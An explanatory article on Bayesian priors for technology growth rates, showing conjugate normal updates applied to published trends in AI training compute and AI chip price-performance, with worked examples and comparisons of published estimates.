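# Bayesian Priors on Technology Growth Rates, Updated with Recent Trend Data

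## Growth rates, doubling times and how a prior is updated

A Bayesian prior on a technology growth rate is a probability distribution for how fast the technology improves, set before the forecaster uses the newest data. In artificial intelligence, forecasters need growth rates for the computing power ("compute") used to train a model, the performance of AI chips per dollar, and the efficiency of algorithms. The recent records on all three are short, often only a few years long. Older records, such as those for computers or solar panels, cover decades but may describe a different process. Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of information. The forecaster writes the older belief as a distribution, summarizes the recent trend as a slope with a margin of error, and multiplies the two.

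### Exponential growth as a straight line

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. The best-known case is Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a generalised version of it on cost records for 53 technologies. Their starting point is the equation

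p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

where p is the cost of the technology in year t and μ is a constant rate of change. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log p(t) = log p(0) + μt

which is the equation of a straight line. The intercept is the logarithm of the starting cost and the slope is the growth rate. So an analyst who wants the growth rate of an exponential trend plots the logarithms of the data against time and fits a line.

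The base of the logarithm only sets the unit of the slope. With base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per year, written g below, and after t years the quantity has grown by a factor of 2^(gt). With natural logarithms, as in Farmer and Lafond's equation, dividing the slope by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives doublings per year.

Published trends come in several units. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. The base-2 logarithm of 5 is 2.32, so g is 2.32 doublings per year and the doubling time, 1/g, is 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Researchers also count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so the same trend is 0.7 OOMs per year, and one OOM equals 3.32 doublings. The table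 converts two more of the dashboard's rates. The doublings column is calculated from Epoch AI's figures, and the other figures are Epoch AI's own.

| Quantity | Times per year | Doublings per year (g) | Doubling time | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5 | 2.32 | 5.2 months | 0.7 |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 1.32 | 9 months | 0.40 |
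| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 0.58 | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

Growth of 49% per year means multiplying by 1.49 each year, and a factor of 5 means growth of 400%. A falling cost has to be inverted to give a growth factor. Farmer and Lafond report that solar modules have become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, so a dollar buys 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as much capacity each year. That is 0.15 doublings per year, or one doubling in about six and a half years.

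### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior is the forecaster's distribution for the growth rate g before the new data come in. A forecaster might think 0.5 doublings per year most likely, 0.3 and 0.7 quite possible, and 1.5 very unlikely.

For each possible growth rate g, the likelihood gives the probability of the observed data if g were the true rate. Rates close to the fitted slope make the data more probable than rates far from it do. How fast the likelihood falls on either side of that slope depends on how many data points there are and how noisy they are.

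The posterior is the distribution for g after the update. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so a growth rate has a high posterior probability only if it was reasonably credible beforehand and fits the data reasonably well.

For most shapes of prior and likelihood a computer has to carry out the multiplication numerically. When both have the shape of a normal distribution (the bell curve) the answer is a short formula, and since the posterior is then normal too, statisticians call the update conjugate. Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, gives the derivation. Let the prior have mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and let the data give a fitted slope b with standard error s (the typical size of the error in the slope). Leaving out constants,

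prior: exp[ −(g − m₀)² / 2s₀² ]

likelihood: exp[ −(b − g)² / 2s² ]

Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents. The sum is still a quadratic expression in g, so the product is another bell curve. Matching the coefficient of g² on both sides gives the variance of the new curve, and matching the coefficient of g gives its mean m₁:

1/s₁² = 1/s₀² + 1/s²

m₁ = (m₀/s₀² + b/s²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s²)

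Precision is one divided by the variance. The posterior precision is the sum of the prior's precision and the data's precision, and the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the fitted slope, each weighted by its precision. The posterior mean always lies between the two, and statisticians call its shift from the fitted slope towards the prior mean "shrinkage".

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster's prior for a technology's growth rate has a mean of 0.5 doublings per year and a standard deviation of 0.2. Recent data give a slope of 0.8 doublings per year with a standard error of 0.1.

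- Prior precision: 1/0.2² = 25
- Data precision: 1/0.1² = 100
- Posterior precision: 25 + 100 = 125, so the standard deviation is 1/√125 = 0.089
- Posterior mean: (25 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.8) / 125 = 0.74

The standard deviation of the data is half that of the prior, so the data have four times the precision and get 80% of the weight. The forecaster's central doubling time drops from 2 years to about 1.35.

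The posterior can then serve as the prior for the next batch of data. Suppose new data give a slope of 0.6, again with a standard error of 0.1. The precision rises to 225 and the mean becomes 0.68. Pooling both batches and updating once gives the same result, as long as the batches do not overlap. In Murphy's version, n observations have equal noise and each adds the same precision, so a prior carries the weight of a certain number of observations (or years, for yearly data).

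The formula gives the same posterior width whether or not the prior and the data agree, which is a drawback. If the slope in the example had been 2.0 instead of 0.8, the posterior mean would have been 1.7 and the posterior standard deviation would still have been 0.089. A mean of 1.7 is six prior standard deviations above the prior mean and three standard errors below the slope, so it would seem strange to someone who trusted either source.

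### Turning a published trend into a likelihood

Most published trends come with an interval but no standard error. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they pool clinical trials, and *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, gives the standard method for ratios. The standard error of the log ratio is the difference between the logarithms of the interval's two ends, divided by 3.29 for a 90% interval or 3.92 for a 95% interval. *Tip for data extraction for meta-analysis*, from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, explains that these divisors come from the normal distribution. 90% of the distribution lies within 1.645 standard errors of the centre, so a 90% interval is 3.29 standard errors wide.

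The first step is to take logarithms, because ratios are not symmetric around 1. Higgins and colleagues point out that a halving (0.5) and a doubling (2) should cancel out, yet their average is 1.25. Their logarithms average to zero. The same applies to growth factors, since a chip price that doubles one year and halves the next ends where it started.

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each of 12 quarters, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, and found growth of 49% per year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It obtained the interval by bootstrap, which means redrawing the data points at random many times, refitting the trend to each redrawn set, and taking the spread of the results. In base-2 logarithms, the growth factors 1.36, 1.49 and 1.66 become 0.44, 0.58 and 0.73 doublings per year. The interval is 0.288 wide, and a 90%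 interval of a normal distribution spans 3.29 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.288 / 3.29 = 0.087. The formula above can then use a normal likelihood with mean 0.58 and standard error 0.087.

The logarithms also provide a check, because the central estimate should be near the middle of the logged interval. This holds even for a very wide interval from Epoch AI, which estimated that the training compute of notable AI models released between February 2022 and May 2024 grew 4.4-fold per year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. On the raw scale, the upper bound is more than twice as far from the estimate as the lower bound, but in doublings per year the upper bound is 1.4 above the estimate and the lower bound is 1.6 below it.

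For the period from 2010 to May 2024, the same analysis gives 4.1-fold growth and an interval of only 3.7 to 4.6. Converted, the standard errors are about 0.90 for the short window and 0.095 for the long one, so the long window has roughly ninety times the precision. Using both in the formula would count the data since 2022 twice, because the long window contains the short one. Using the data up to February 2022 as the prior and the later data as the likelihood avoids this.

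A standard error obtained this way covers only the scatter around the trend the analyst chose to fit, and omits uncertainty about which data to include. For models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they appeared, Epoch AI estimates that compute grew 4.2-fold per year after 2018 (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9) if two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are excluded, and 3.3-fold (2.8 to 4.1) if they are included. Each estimate lies outside the other's interval, so a forecaster who takes either interval at face value is overconfident. Widening the standard error by hand before the update is a reasonable, if inelegant, response.

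### Why the update uses the growth rate

People usually quote doubling times, but it is better to convert them to growth rates before updating. The error in a fitted slope is roughly symmetric, while the error in its reciprocal, which gives the doubling time, is not. For example, Epoch AI's chip trend has a doubling time of 1.7 years with an interval of 1.4 to 2.3. The interval extends twice as far on the slow side as on the fast side, so a normal curve fits it badly.

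Averaging doubling times also gives the wrong expected number of doublings. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to a doubling every year and a doubling every four years. The average doubling time is 2.5 years, which implies four doublings in a decade. But the two cases give 10 and 2.5 doublings, which average 6.25. Averaging the growth rates, 1 and 0.25 doublings per year, gives 0.625 per year, or the correct 6.25 per decade. In *Quantitative analysis of tumor growth rate and changes in tumor marker level*, Mehrara, Forssell-Aronsson and colleagues report that doubling time misestimates the average growth rate of tumours when the uncertainty is considerable, and that the growth rate itself is less affected.

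Using doubling times instead of growth rates in a Bayesian update distorts the weights. In the invented example, applying the precision formula to doubling times, with the standard deviations converted by the usual approximation, gives a posterior doubling time of 1.28 years instead of 1.35. At slow rates, a small change in the rate makes a large change in the doubling time, so the slow prior appears more uncertain than it is, and the faster estimate gains weight only because it is faster.

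Doubling time stops being usable when growth is near zero. A slope of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.15 has a 90% interval from about −0.05 to 0.45. Converted to doubling times, that interval runs from 2.2 years up through infinity to a halving time of about 20 years. Forecasting dates requires dividing by the growth rate at some point, and the safe time to do so is after the update, on the posterior.

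### When the noise is itself an estimate

The normal formula treats the standard error as known, but in practice the analyst estimates it from the same few points that gave the slope. Murphy shows that, for the mean of n observations and with no prior information about the mean or the noise, the posterior then has the shape of a Student t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. The tails are heavier when there are fewer degrees of freedom. A mean has n − 1 degrees of freedom, and a fitted line has n − 2 because a line requires estimating both a slope and an intercept.

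With 12 points and 10 degrees of freedom, a 90% interval extends 1.81 standard errors to each side, compared with 1.645 under the normal curve. With five yearly growth rates and 4 degrees of freedom, it extends 2.13. The chance of an error larger than three standard errors is about 0.3% under the normal curve and about 4% with 4 degrees of freedom. Higgins and colleagues warn that if the original analyst computed a small-sample interval from a t distribution, the divisor used to convert the interval's width to a standard error must come from that distribution too (3.62 instead of 3.29 for a 90% interval with 10 degrees of freedom).

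A forecaster can also include a prior in this version by tying the prior's width to the unknown noise and adding a second prior for the noise itself. In Murphy's formulas the posterior mean is still a weighted average, but the estimate of the noise now includes a term that grows with the squared gap between the prior mean and the data mean. A larger gap therefore widens the posterior, which never happens in the simple formula. These formulas assume that the prior is vaguer when the data are noisier. A forecaster whose prior is a fixed range in doublings per year has no reason to assume this, and can instead multiply the prior by the t-shaped likelihood numerically over a grid of possible growth rates.

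### What divides forecasters

Two people can apply this algebra correctly to the same technology and still reach very different estimates. They differ over where the prior comes from, how much to update on a year of data, and whether the growth rate is constant.

A prior based on past growth depends on which history the forecaster uses. Epoch AI estimates that from 2010 to June 2020, training compute grew 3.2-fold per year for notable models in general (90% interval 2.7 to 3.8) and 6.9-fold for models among the ten largest of their time (5.9 to 8.0). It estimates that training compute for frontier language models has since grown about 5-fold per year, with an interval of 4 to 6, so the central rate falls between the two earlier intervals. Other forecasters use a hierarchical model to estimate a distribution of growth rates across many technologies, not only AI.

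How much a year of data should change an estimate of the growth rate depends on whether shocks are temporary or permanent. If they are temporary and the series returns to its trend line, each new point quickly reduces uncertainty about the slope. Farmer and Lafond argue for a random walk with drift, in which shocks are permanent and accumulate. This model forecast their cost series better on average, especially over short horizons, although most of the series were too short for a formal test between the two models. Under a random walk, a lucky run of years is hard to distinguish from a faster trend, and a standard error that assumes temporary noise can be far too small.

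Farmer and Lafond found clear breaks in some of the historical trends they studied, but these were not so large or common as to make forecasting hopeless. The evidence for AI is mixed. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that no model of changing growth robustly beat a plain exponential for notable AI models, but it found strong evidence that growth among the largest ones slowed at some point in the last decade. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold per year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold per year since 2024. The trend in chip price-performance is harder to interpret because it improved by only 6% per year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Those rates are about 0.08 and 1 doublings per year, and both fall outside the interval around the fitted trend, 0.44 to 0.73. Forecasters who see this as the normal cycle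 of chip generations around a steady trend will update their priors on the same 12 quarters by very different amounts from those who see a change in the growth rate.

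## The case for relying on the recent trend

Some forecasters fit a straight line to the logarithms of the recent data and report the slope with an interval, adding no outside belief about how fast the technology ought to improve. They argue that recent data come from the process at work today, while older data may come from one that has ended. They also argue that anyone with the same data can repeat the fit, whereas a prior depends on the forecaster's judgement. Epoch AI comes close to this position in its 2024 analysis of training compute. It recommends growth of 4 to 5 times per year as the baseline for expectations, and leaves forecasters to consider bottlenecks and speed-ups afterwards.

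Analysts fit lines in the same way to chip price-performance, global chip capacity and the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Training compute is the best case for studying the method, because researchers have published fitted rates for it several times since 2018.

The argument about regimes has good support in the data on machine learning training compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010 (19 models, 95% interval 17.0 to 29.3) and every 5.6 months from 2010 to early 2022 (98 models, 5.0 to 6.2). At the older rate, compute would have grown 20-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition model of September 2012, and May 2020. According to Epoch AI's model database, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released that month, used about 660,000 times as much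 compute as AlexNet.

### Fitting the line and its interval

Each model contributes one point: its release date t and the base-2 logarithm y of its training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

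where t̄ and ȳ are averages and the sums run over all models. If σ is the typical vertical distance between a model and the line, the standard error of the slope is

s = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

The standard error shrinks with more models and a longer period. The scatter σ is large for AI models. For example, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about 35,000 times as much compute as DiT-XL/2, an image generator from the same month. With many models, the interval can still be narrow. Epoch AI fitted a line to 428 notable models from 2010 to September 2025 and used the slope's standard error to get 4.7-fold growth per year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2.

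The bootstrap, which Epoch AI used for its chip trend, needs no formula for the standard error. Each round draws n models with replacement from a list of n, so some models appear several times and others not at all, and fits a slope to the sample. Sevilla and colleagues and Epoch AI both ran 1,000 rounds. The 50th and 950th of the 1,000 sorted slopes are the ends of a 90% interval. Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied every compute figure by a random factor between ½ and 2 in each round, because they expected most of their estimates to be accurate only within a factor of about two.

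With hundreds of models, the bootstrap and standard-error methods give similar intervals. Epoch AI's bootstrap interval for 2010 to May 2024 is 0.31 doublings per year wide, compared with 0.27 for the standard-error interval on the larger set. With few models, the bootstrap mostly shows how uncertain the estimate is. For 13 game-playing systems, Sevilla and colleagues estimated a slope between 0.0 and 1.1 orders of magnitude per year.

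### The published rates

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AI Impacts, a research group that reproduced the chart but did not verify its calculations, quotes the caption's figure of 3.43 months for the line of best fit. That is 3.5 doublings, or about 11-fold growth, per year, which OpenAI rounded to 10-fold. Sevilla and colleagues count 15 systems in the analysis. OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate it. OpenAI gave no uncertainty interval for the growth rate.

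OpenAI estimated the compute in the chart *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* in two ways. Where a paper described the model fully, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, assuming they ran at about a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day). OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of 2 to 3 of the true values.

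In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated a much slower rate, about 4.4-fold per year for all models since 2010. For the 16 models they classed as large-scale, from September 2015 onwards, growth was slower still, with a doubling every 9.9 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1). Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 4.1-fold per year is based on 333 notable models. The training compute of notable language models had grown 9.5-fold per year since June 2017, but Epoch AI attributes this to their low starting point. Among language models that were in the ten largest when released, growth slowed to about 5-fold per year around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest models of any kind. The latest rate, 5-fold per year on Epoch AI's dashboard as updated in November 2026, is based on language models that were in the five largest when released.

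The table converts all of these to doublings per year.

| Estimate | Period | Models counted | Doublings per year | Interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 2012 to 2017 | 15 | 3.5 | none | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 2010 to Feb 2022 | 98 | 2.1 | 1.9 to 2.4 (95%) | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024, notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 333 | 2.0 | 1.9 to 2.2 (90%) | 5.9 months |
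| Epoch AI, 2024, largest models | 2018 to May 2024 | ten largest at each date | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.3 (90%) | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026, language models | since 2020 | five largest at each date | 2.3 | 2.0 to 2.6 (90%) | 5.2 months |

The rates from 2022 onwards are close together, but they don't independently confirm each other, because the later samples contain many of the earlier models.

### How far the 2018 trend overshot

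OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Doubling that figure every 3.4 months from October 2017 gives the "2018 trend" column below. The actual figures are Epoch AI's estimates for models that were the largest in its database when they came out.

| Model | Date | 2018 trend (FLOP) | Estimated actual (FLOP) | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
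| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 290 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2.4 × 10³¹ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 48,000 times |

The size of the overshoot depends on where the extrapolation starts. Lyzhov (2021) estimated in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that staying on the trend in early 2021 would have taken roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, a smaller gap than this calculation gives for that date. Lyzhov counted less than one doubling in the compute of the largest training run in the three years after 2018, compared with about ten in the three years before.

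Evidence other than the fitted trend suggested at the time that the growth might not last. Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI's own figures support this. It believed that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars and put the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion per year. At tenfold growth per year, a $5 million cluster reaches $1 trillion in a little over five years, unless chips become cheaper or training runs become longer. OpenAI noted that cost would eventually limit the trend, and claimed only that it would be a mistake to be confident that growth would stop in the short term. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post, extended the trend to training costs of $10 billion to $100 billion in 2024 and concluded that nobody could rely on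 the trend.

### What defenders of the trend reply

One reply is that the 2018 estimate was a poor example of the method, since it came from a handful of chosen models and had no interval. Sevilla and colleagues refitted the period from AlexNet to the end of 2017 with 31 models and got nearly the same rate, a doubling every 3.7 months, but with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. That interval includes their estimate for 2012 to 2022, 5.7 months. A forecaster who had published the interval in 2018 would have overestimated growth with the central estimate but would have warned readers that the true rate could be much slower.

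That defence does not cover every fit. The seven large-scale models between late 2015 and the end of 2017 lie almost exactly on a line, with a doubling time of 3.0 months and an interval of 2.1 to 3.5. For the 15 large-scale models that followed, the doubling time is 8.7 months, with an interval of 5.4 to 14.6. The bootstrap resamples only the models in the fit, so its interval does not account for a change in the trend after the last of them.

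Sevilla and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which OpenAI mixed two separate trends. Compute for regular models doubled every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterwards, while a new group of expensive projects started at a far higher level. But the researchers first sorted the models by eye and then chose a numerical threshold to match, and they were not confident in the distinction. Epoch AI has since dropped that definition of the frontier and now uses the ten largest models at each date. On the same data for 2010 to May 2024, the old definition gives 3.7-fold growth per year (90% interval 3.4 to 4.0) and the new one gives 5.3-fold (4.9 to 5.7). The number of models included matters much less. Using anywhere from the top 5 to the top 20 gives between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold growth per year, and in a separate analysis of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI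 found no statistically significant difference between the top 5, 10 and 15.

Defenders can also point out that open data let others find mistakes. Epoch AI's database now puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 230 times less than the 2018 figure implies. With the new figure, the doubling time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero is 5.8 months, close to the later estimates. The correction doesn't fully explain the fast trend, though. Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT, is now estimated at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and measuring from AlexNet to GNMT still gives a doubling every 3.5 months. The error in the AlphaGo Zero figure is also far larger than the factor of two that Sevilla and colleagues allowed for in their bootstrap.

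The best evidence for the method comes from the later fits. Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 at 4-fold and 5-fold annual growth and got 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared with about 2 × 10²⁵. That test favors the method, because the growth rates came partly from the period being tested. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have had annual rates of 3.2-fold to 6.9-fold, giving a range of 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the top is almost nine times the bottom. A cleaner test starts from Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. Growth of 4 to 5 times per year gives 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, and Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. This test covers one model over 19 months, so it supports the rate only over a short horizon.

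### "No prior" is also a prior

Reporting the fitted slope b and its standard error s without adding any outside belief is equivalent to a Bayesian update with a flat prior, which gives every growth rate g the same density. In the normal update, as the prior's standard deviation grows without limit, the posterior mean approaches b and the posterior standard deviation approaches s.

A flat prior depends on the unit. Suppose a forecaster thinks in doubling times, D = 1/g, and gives every doubling time the same density c. A small change dg in the growth rate changes the doubling time by dg/g², ignoring the sign. The probability of a small range must be the same in both units, so

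p(g) dg = c dD = (c / g²) dg

and the density on the growth rate is proportional to 1/g². This prior favours slow growth. Doubling times between 1 and 2 years correspond to rates between 0.5 and 1, while those between 2 and 3 years have the same probability but squeeze it into rates between 0.33 and 0.5. If all doubling times from 3 months to 10 years are equally likely, rates above one doubling per year get only 8% of the probability, and every estimate in the first table is above that.

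The effect on the posterior follows from adding logarithms. The log of the prior is −2 ln g plus a constant, and near the fitted slope b this is roughly a straight line with slope −2/b. Adding a straight line with slope k to the logarithm of a normal curve moves the centre of the curve by k × s² and leaves its width alone. So the shift is

Δ ≈ −2s² / b

A forecaster who puts a flat prior on the yearly growth factor, G = 2^g, makes the opposite error. Since dG is proportional to 2^g dg, the prior on g is proportional to 2^g, and the posterior shifts up by 0.69 × s². The table shows both shifts for three of Epoch AI's fits.

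| Fit | b | s | Flat prior on doubling time | Flat prior on yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest language models, since 2020 | 2.32 | 0.18 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Ten largest language models, mid-2020 to May 2024 | 2.32 | 0.38 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Notable models, Feb 2022 to May 2024 | 2.14 | 0.90 | −0.77 | +0.57 |

The choice of unit changes the doubling time by less than 2% for the tight fit in the first row. For the loose fit in the last row, two forecasters who both claim to have no prior would report growth of 2.6-fold and 6.5-fold per year from the same models, compared with the fitted 4.4-fold.

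The approximation understates the problem in the last row. When the slope is less than about 2.8 standard errors from zero, the posterior under a flat prior on doubling time has no peak near the data. Its density keeps rising as g falls towards zero. Because the prior gives equal weight to every doubling time, however long, the total probability is infinite unless the forecaster sets a maximum. The mean growth rate then depends heavily on that arbitrary maximum. It is about 0.8 doublings per year with a maximum doubling time of 10 years, and about 1.1 with a maximum of 5 years.

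A flat prior on the growth rate is the easiest of the three to defend, because the error in a fitted slope is roughly symmetric on that scale. But before the data come in, it treats 10 doublings per year as just as plausible as 2. For training compute, chip prices make that assumption unreasonable, and a short, noisy record may not be enough to correct it.

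## The case for starting from the long-run rate

The obvious prior for a technology's future growth rate is its average rate over the whole record. On this view, a few recent years of data should move that estimate only as far as their precision warrants. Growth over a short period also reflects product cycles, shortages and shifts in what people buy, much of which averages out over a long record.

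Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, turned the general idea into a rule that forecasters should be conservative. Under this rule, forecasters seek out all the knowledge that bears on the problem and make forecasts that agree with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, accepted the main ideas but warned against applying the rule automatically, because no single method of extrapolation suits every problem. In a Bayesian update, the width of the prior determines how conservative the forecaster is.

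Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive is an example of this approach. As quoted by Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that computing performance per dollar would double about every 2.5 years around 2025. That is between the doubling time of 1 to 2 years under Moore's law until the mid-2000s and the 3 to 4 years seen from about 2008 to 2018. Epoch AI's latest fit for AI chips has a doubling time of 1.7 years. Cotra's assumed growth was too slow by that measure, but extrapolating the 2008–2018 trend would have been further off.

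### The long record for chips

In 2022, Epoch AI merged two datasets of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. The merged data covered 470 models that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI divided each chip's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its price and fitted a line to the logarithms of the results. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72.

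That is 0.41 doublings per year, with a standard error of 0.02. The dataset included only chips with a known price, which might have biased the trend, so Epoch AI also looked at the speed of 1,848 GPUs, with or without known prices. The trend in speed was almost the same.

The rate depends on the choice of chips. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years (95% interval 1.54 to 3.13) for 26 GPUs that researchers had used in well-known machine learning work, and every 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best performance per dollar in each month. Epoch AI preferred the figure of about 2.5 years for all GPUs. It suspected that the faster rate for machine learning chips came partly from laboratories spending more to get top GPUs over time, which would raise measured growth even if hardware improved no faster.

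Later studies give similar rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts the doubling time at 2.1 years for 33 machine learning chips, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9. For *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues studied only datacenter chips from NVIDIA, the dominant supplier, and found prices for 68 of them. The table converts the published rates to doublings per year.

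| Estimate | Chips | Period | Doublings per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2022, all GPUs | 470 | 2006–2021 | 0.41 | 2.46 |
| Epoch AI 2022, GPUs used in machine learning | 26 | 2006–2021 | 0.48 | 2.07 |
| Epoch AI 2022, best GPU of each month | 57 | 2006–2021 | 0.34 | 2.95 |
| Epoch AI 2023, machine learning chips | 33 | 2010–2023 | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit speed | 68 | 2007–2025 | 0.39 | 2.5 |
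| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit speed | 68 | 2007–2025 | 0.49 | 2.0 |

An older record also supports a rate near 0.4. AI Impacts found that the price-performance of ordinary processors had grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or 0.43 doublings per year.

### The update with three prior widths

The new data are Epoch AI's 12 quarters of chip sales from 2023 to 2025, which do not overlap with the 2022 study's period. Their slope is 0.575 doublings per year, with a standard error of 0.087.

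With a prior mean of 0.407 (1/2.46) and a prior standard deviation of 0.10, the update goes as follows.

- Prior precision: 1/0.10² = 100
- Data precision: 1/0.087² = 132
- Posterior mean: (100 × 0.407 + 132 × 0.575) / 232 = 0.503 doublings per year
- Posterior doubling time: 1/0.503 = 2.0 years

The next table repeats the calculation for a tighter and a looser prior with the same mean.

| Prior standard deviation | Weight on the new data | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Doubling time (years) | 90% interval (years) |
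|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 0.415 | 0.019 | 2.4 | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| 0.10 | 57% | 0.503 | 0.066 | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| 0.20 | 84% | 0.548 | 0.080 | 1.8 | 1.5 to 2.4 |

The three forecasters agree on the long-run rate and the new data, but the first hardly reacts to the last three years and the third mostly follows them. The prior and the data get equal weight when the prior's standard deviation is 0.087, the same as the standard error of the new slope.

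The prior's mean has less effect if the prior is reasonably wide. With a standard deviation of 0.10, moving the mean from 0.34 (the best GPU of each month) to 0.48 (machine learning GPUs) changes the posterior doubling time from 2.1 to 1.9 years. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the same move changes it from 2.9 to 2.1 years, because the posterior stays close to the prior mean. A forecast with a very tight prior therefore depends heavily on which chips the forecaster counts.

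### How wide the prior should be

The standard error from the 2022 fit, 0.02, is not a suitable width for the prior because it measures only how precisely the average rate between 2006 and 2021 was estimated from 470 chips. With ten times as many chips from the same years, the standard error would be smaller, but we would know no more about the late 2020s. Epoch AI said that it did not attempt to project future price-performance in the 2022 study.

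A prior for the future rate needs a second term:

s₀² = (standard error of the past average)² + τ²

where τ is the typical difference between the average rate in the past and the rate in the period to be forecast. With a standard error of 0.02 and τ of 0.10, s₀ is 0.102, so the precision of the past average barely matters. The forecaster has to judge τ, since a single fitted line gives no information about it.

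The spread of earlier estimates is a rough guide to how wide the prior should be. Epoch AI's 2022 study lists eight from previous work, covering GPUs and ordinary processors in various periods and number formats, with doubling times from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Converted to doublings per year, they have a standard deviation of 0.16. A prior that wide gives a posterior doubling time of 1.9 years. The underlying rate probably varies less between periods than 0.16, because some of the spread comes from differences in method, but 0.02 still seems far too narrow.

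Epoch AI also judged that a doubling time under 2 years or over 3 was implausible given the data. Treating that range as a 95% interval gives a standard deviation of about 0.04 and a posterior doubling time of 2.3 years. But this judgement was about the past trend, so a forecaster who uses it as a prior assumes that the trend continues.

There are physical reasons to doubt that the long-run rate will continue indefinitely. *Predicting GPU performance*, a summary of Epoch AI's model of how far transistors can shrink, concludes that improving GPUs will become significantly harder around the mid-2030s unless chipmakers move beyond the current type of transistor. The full study, also titled *Predicting GPU Performance*, cites Cotra's argument that the price of computation will level off after improving by about six orders of magnitude from 2020. That is about 20 doublings, or nearly fifty years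 at the long-run rate, so the transistor limit would slow progress much earlier. A forecast for 2028 can mostly ignore both limits, but one for 2040 needs a wider prior with more weight on slow growth.

### What the two series measure

The old and new slopes measure different things, although the update above treats them as two measurements of the same rate. The 2022 study counts each GPU model once, whether it was a gaming card or a datacenter chip, and uses its launch price. The newer series divides the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, so a chip counts in proportion to its sales.

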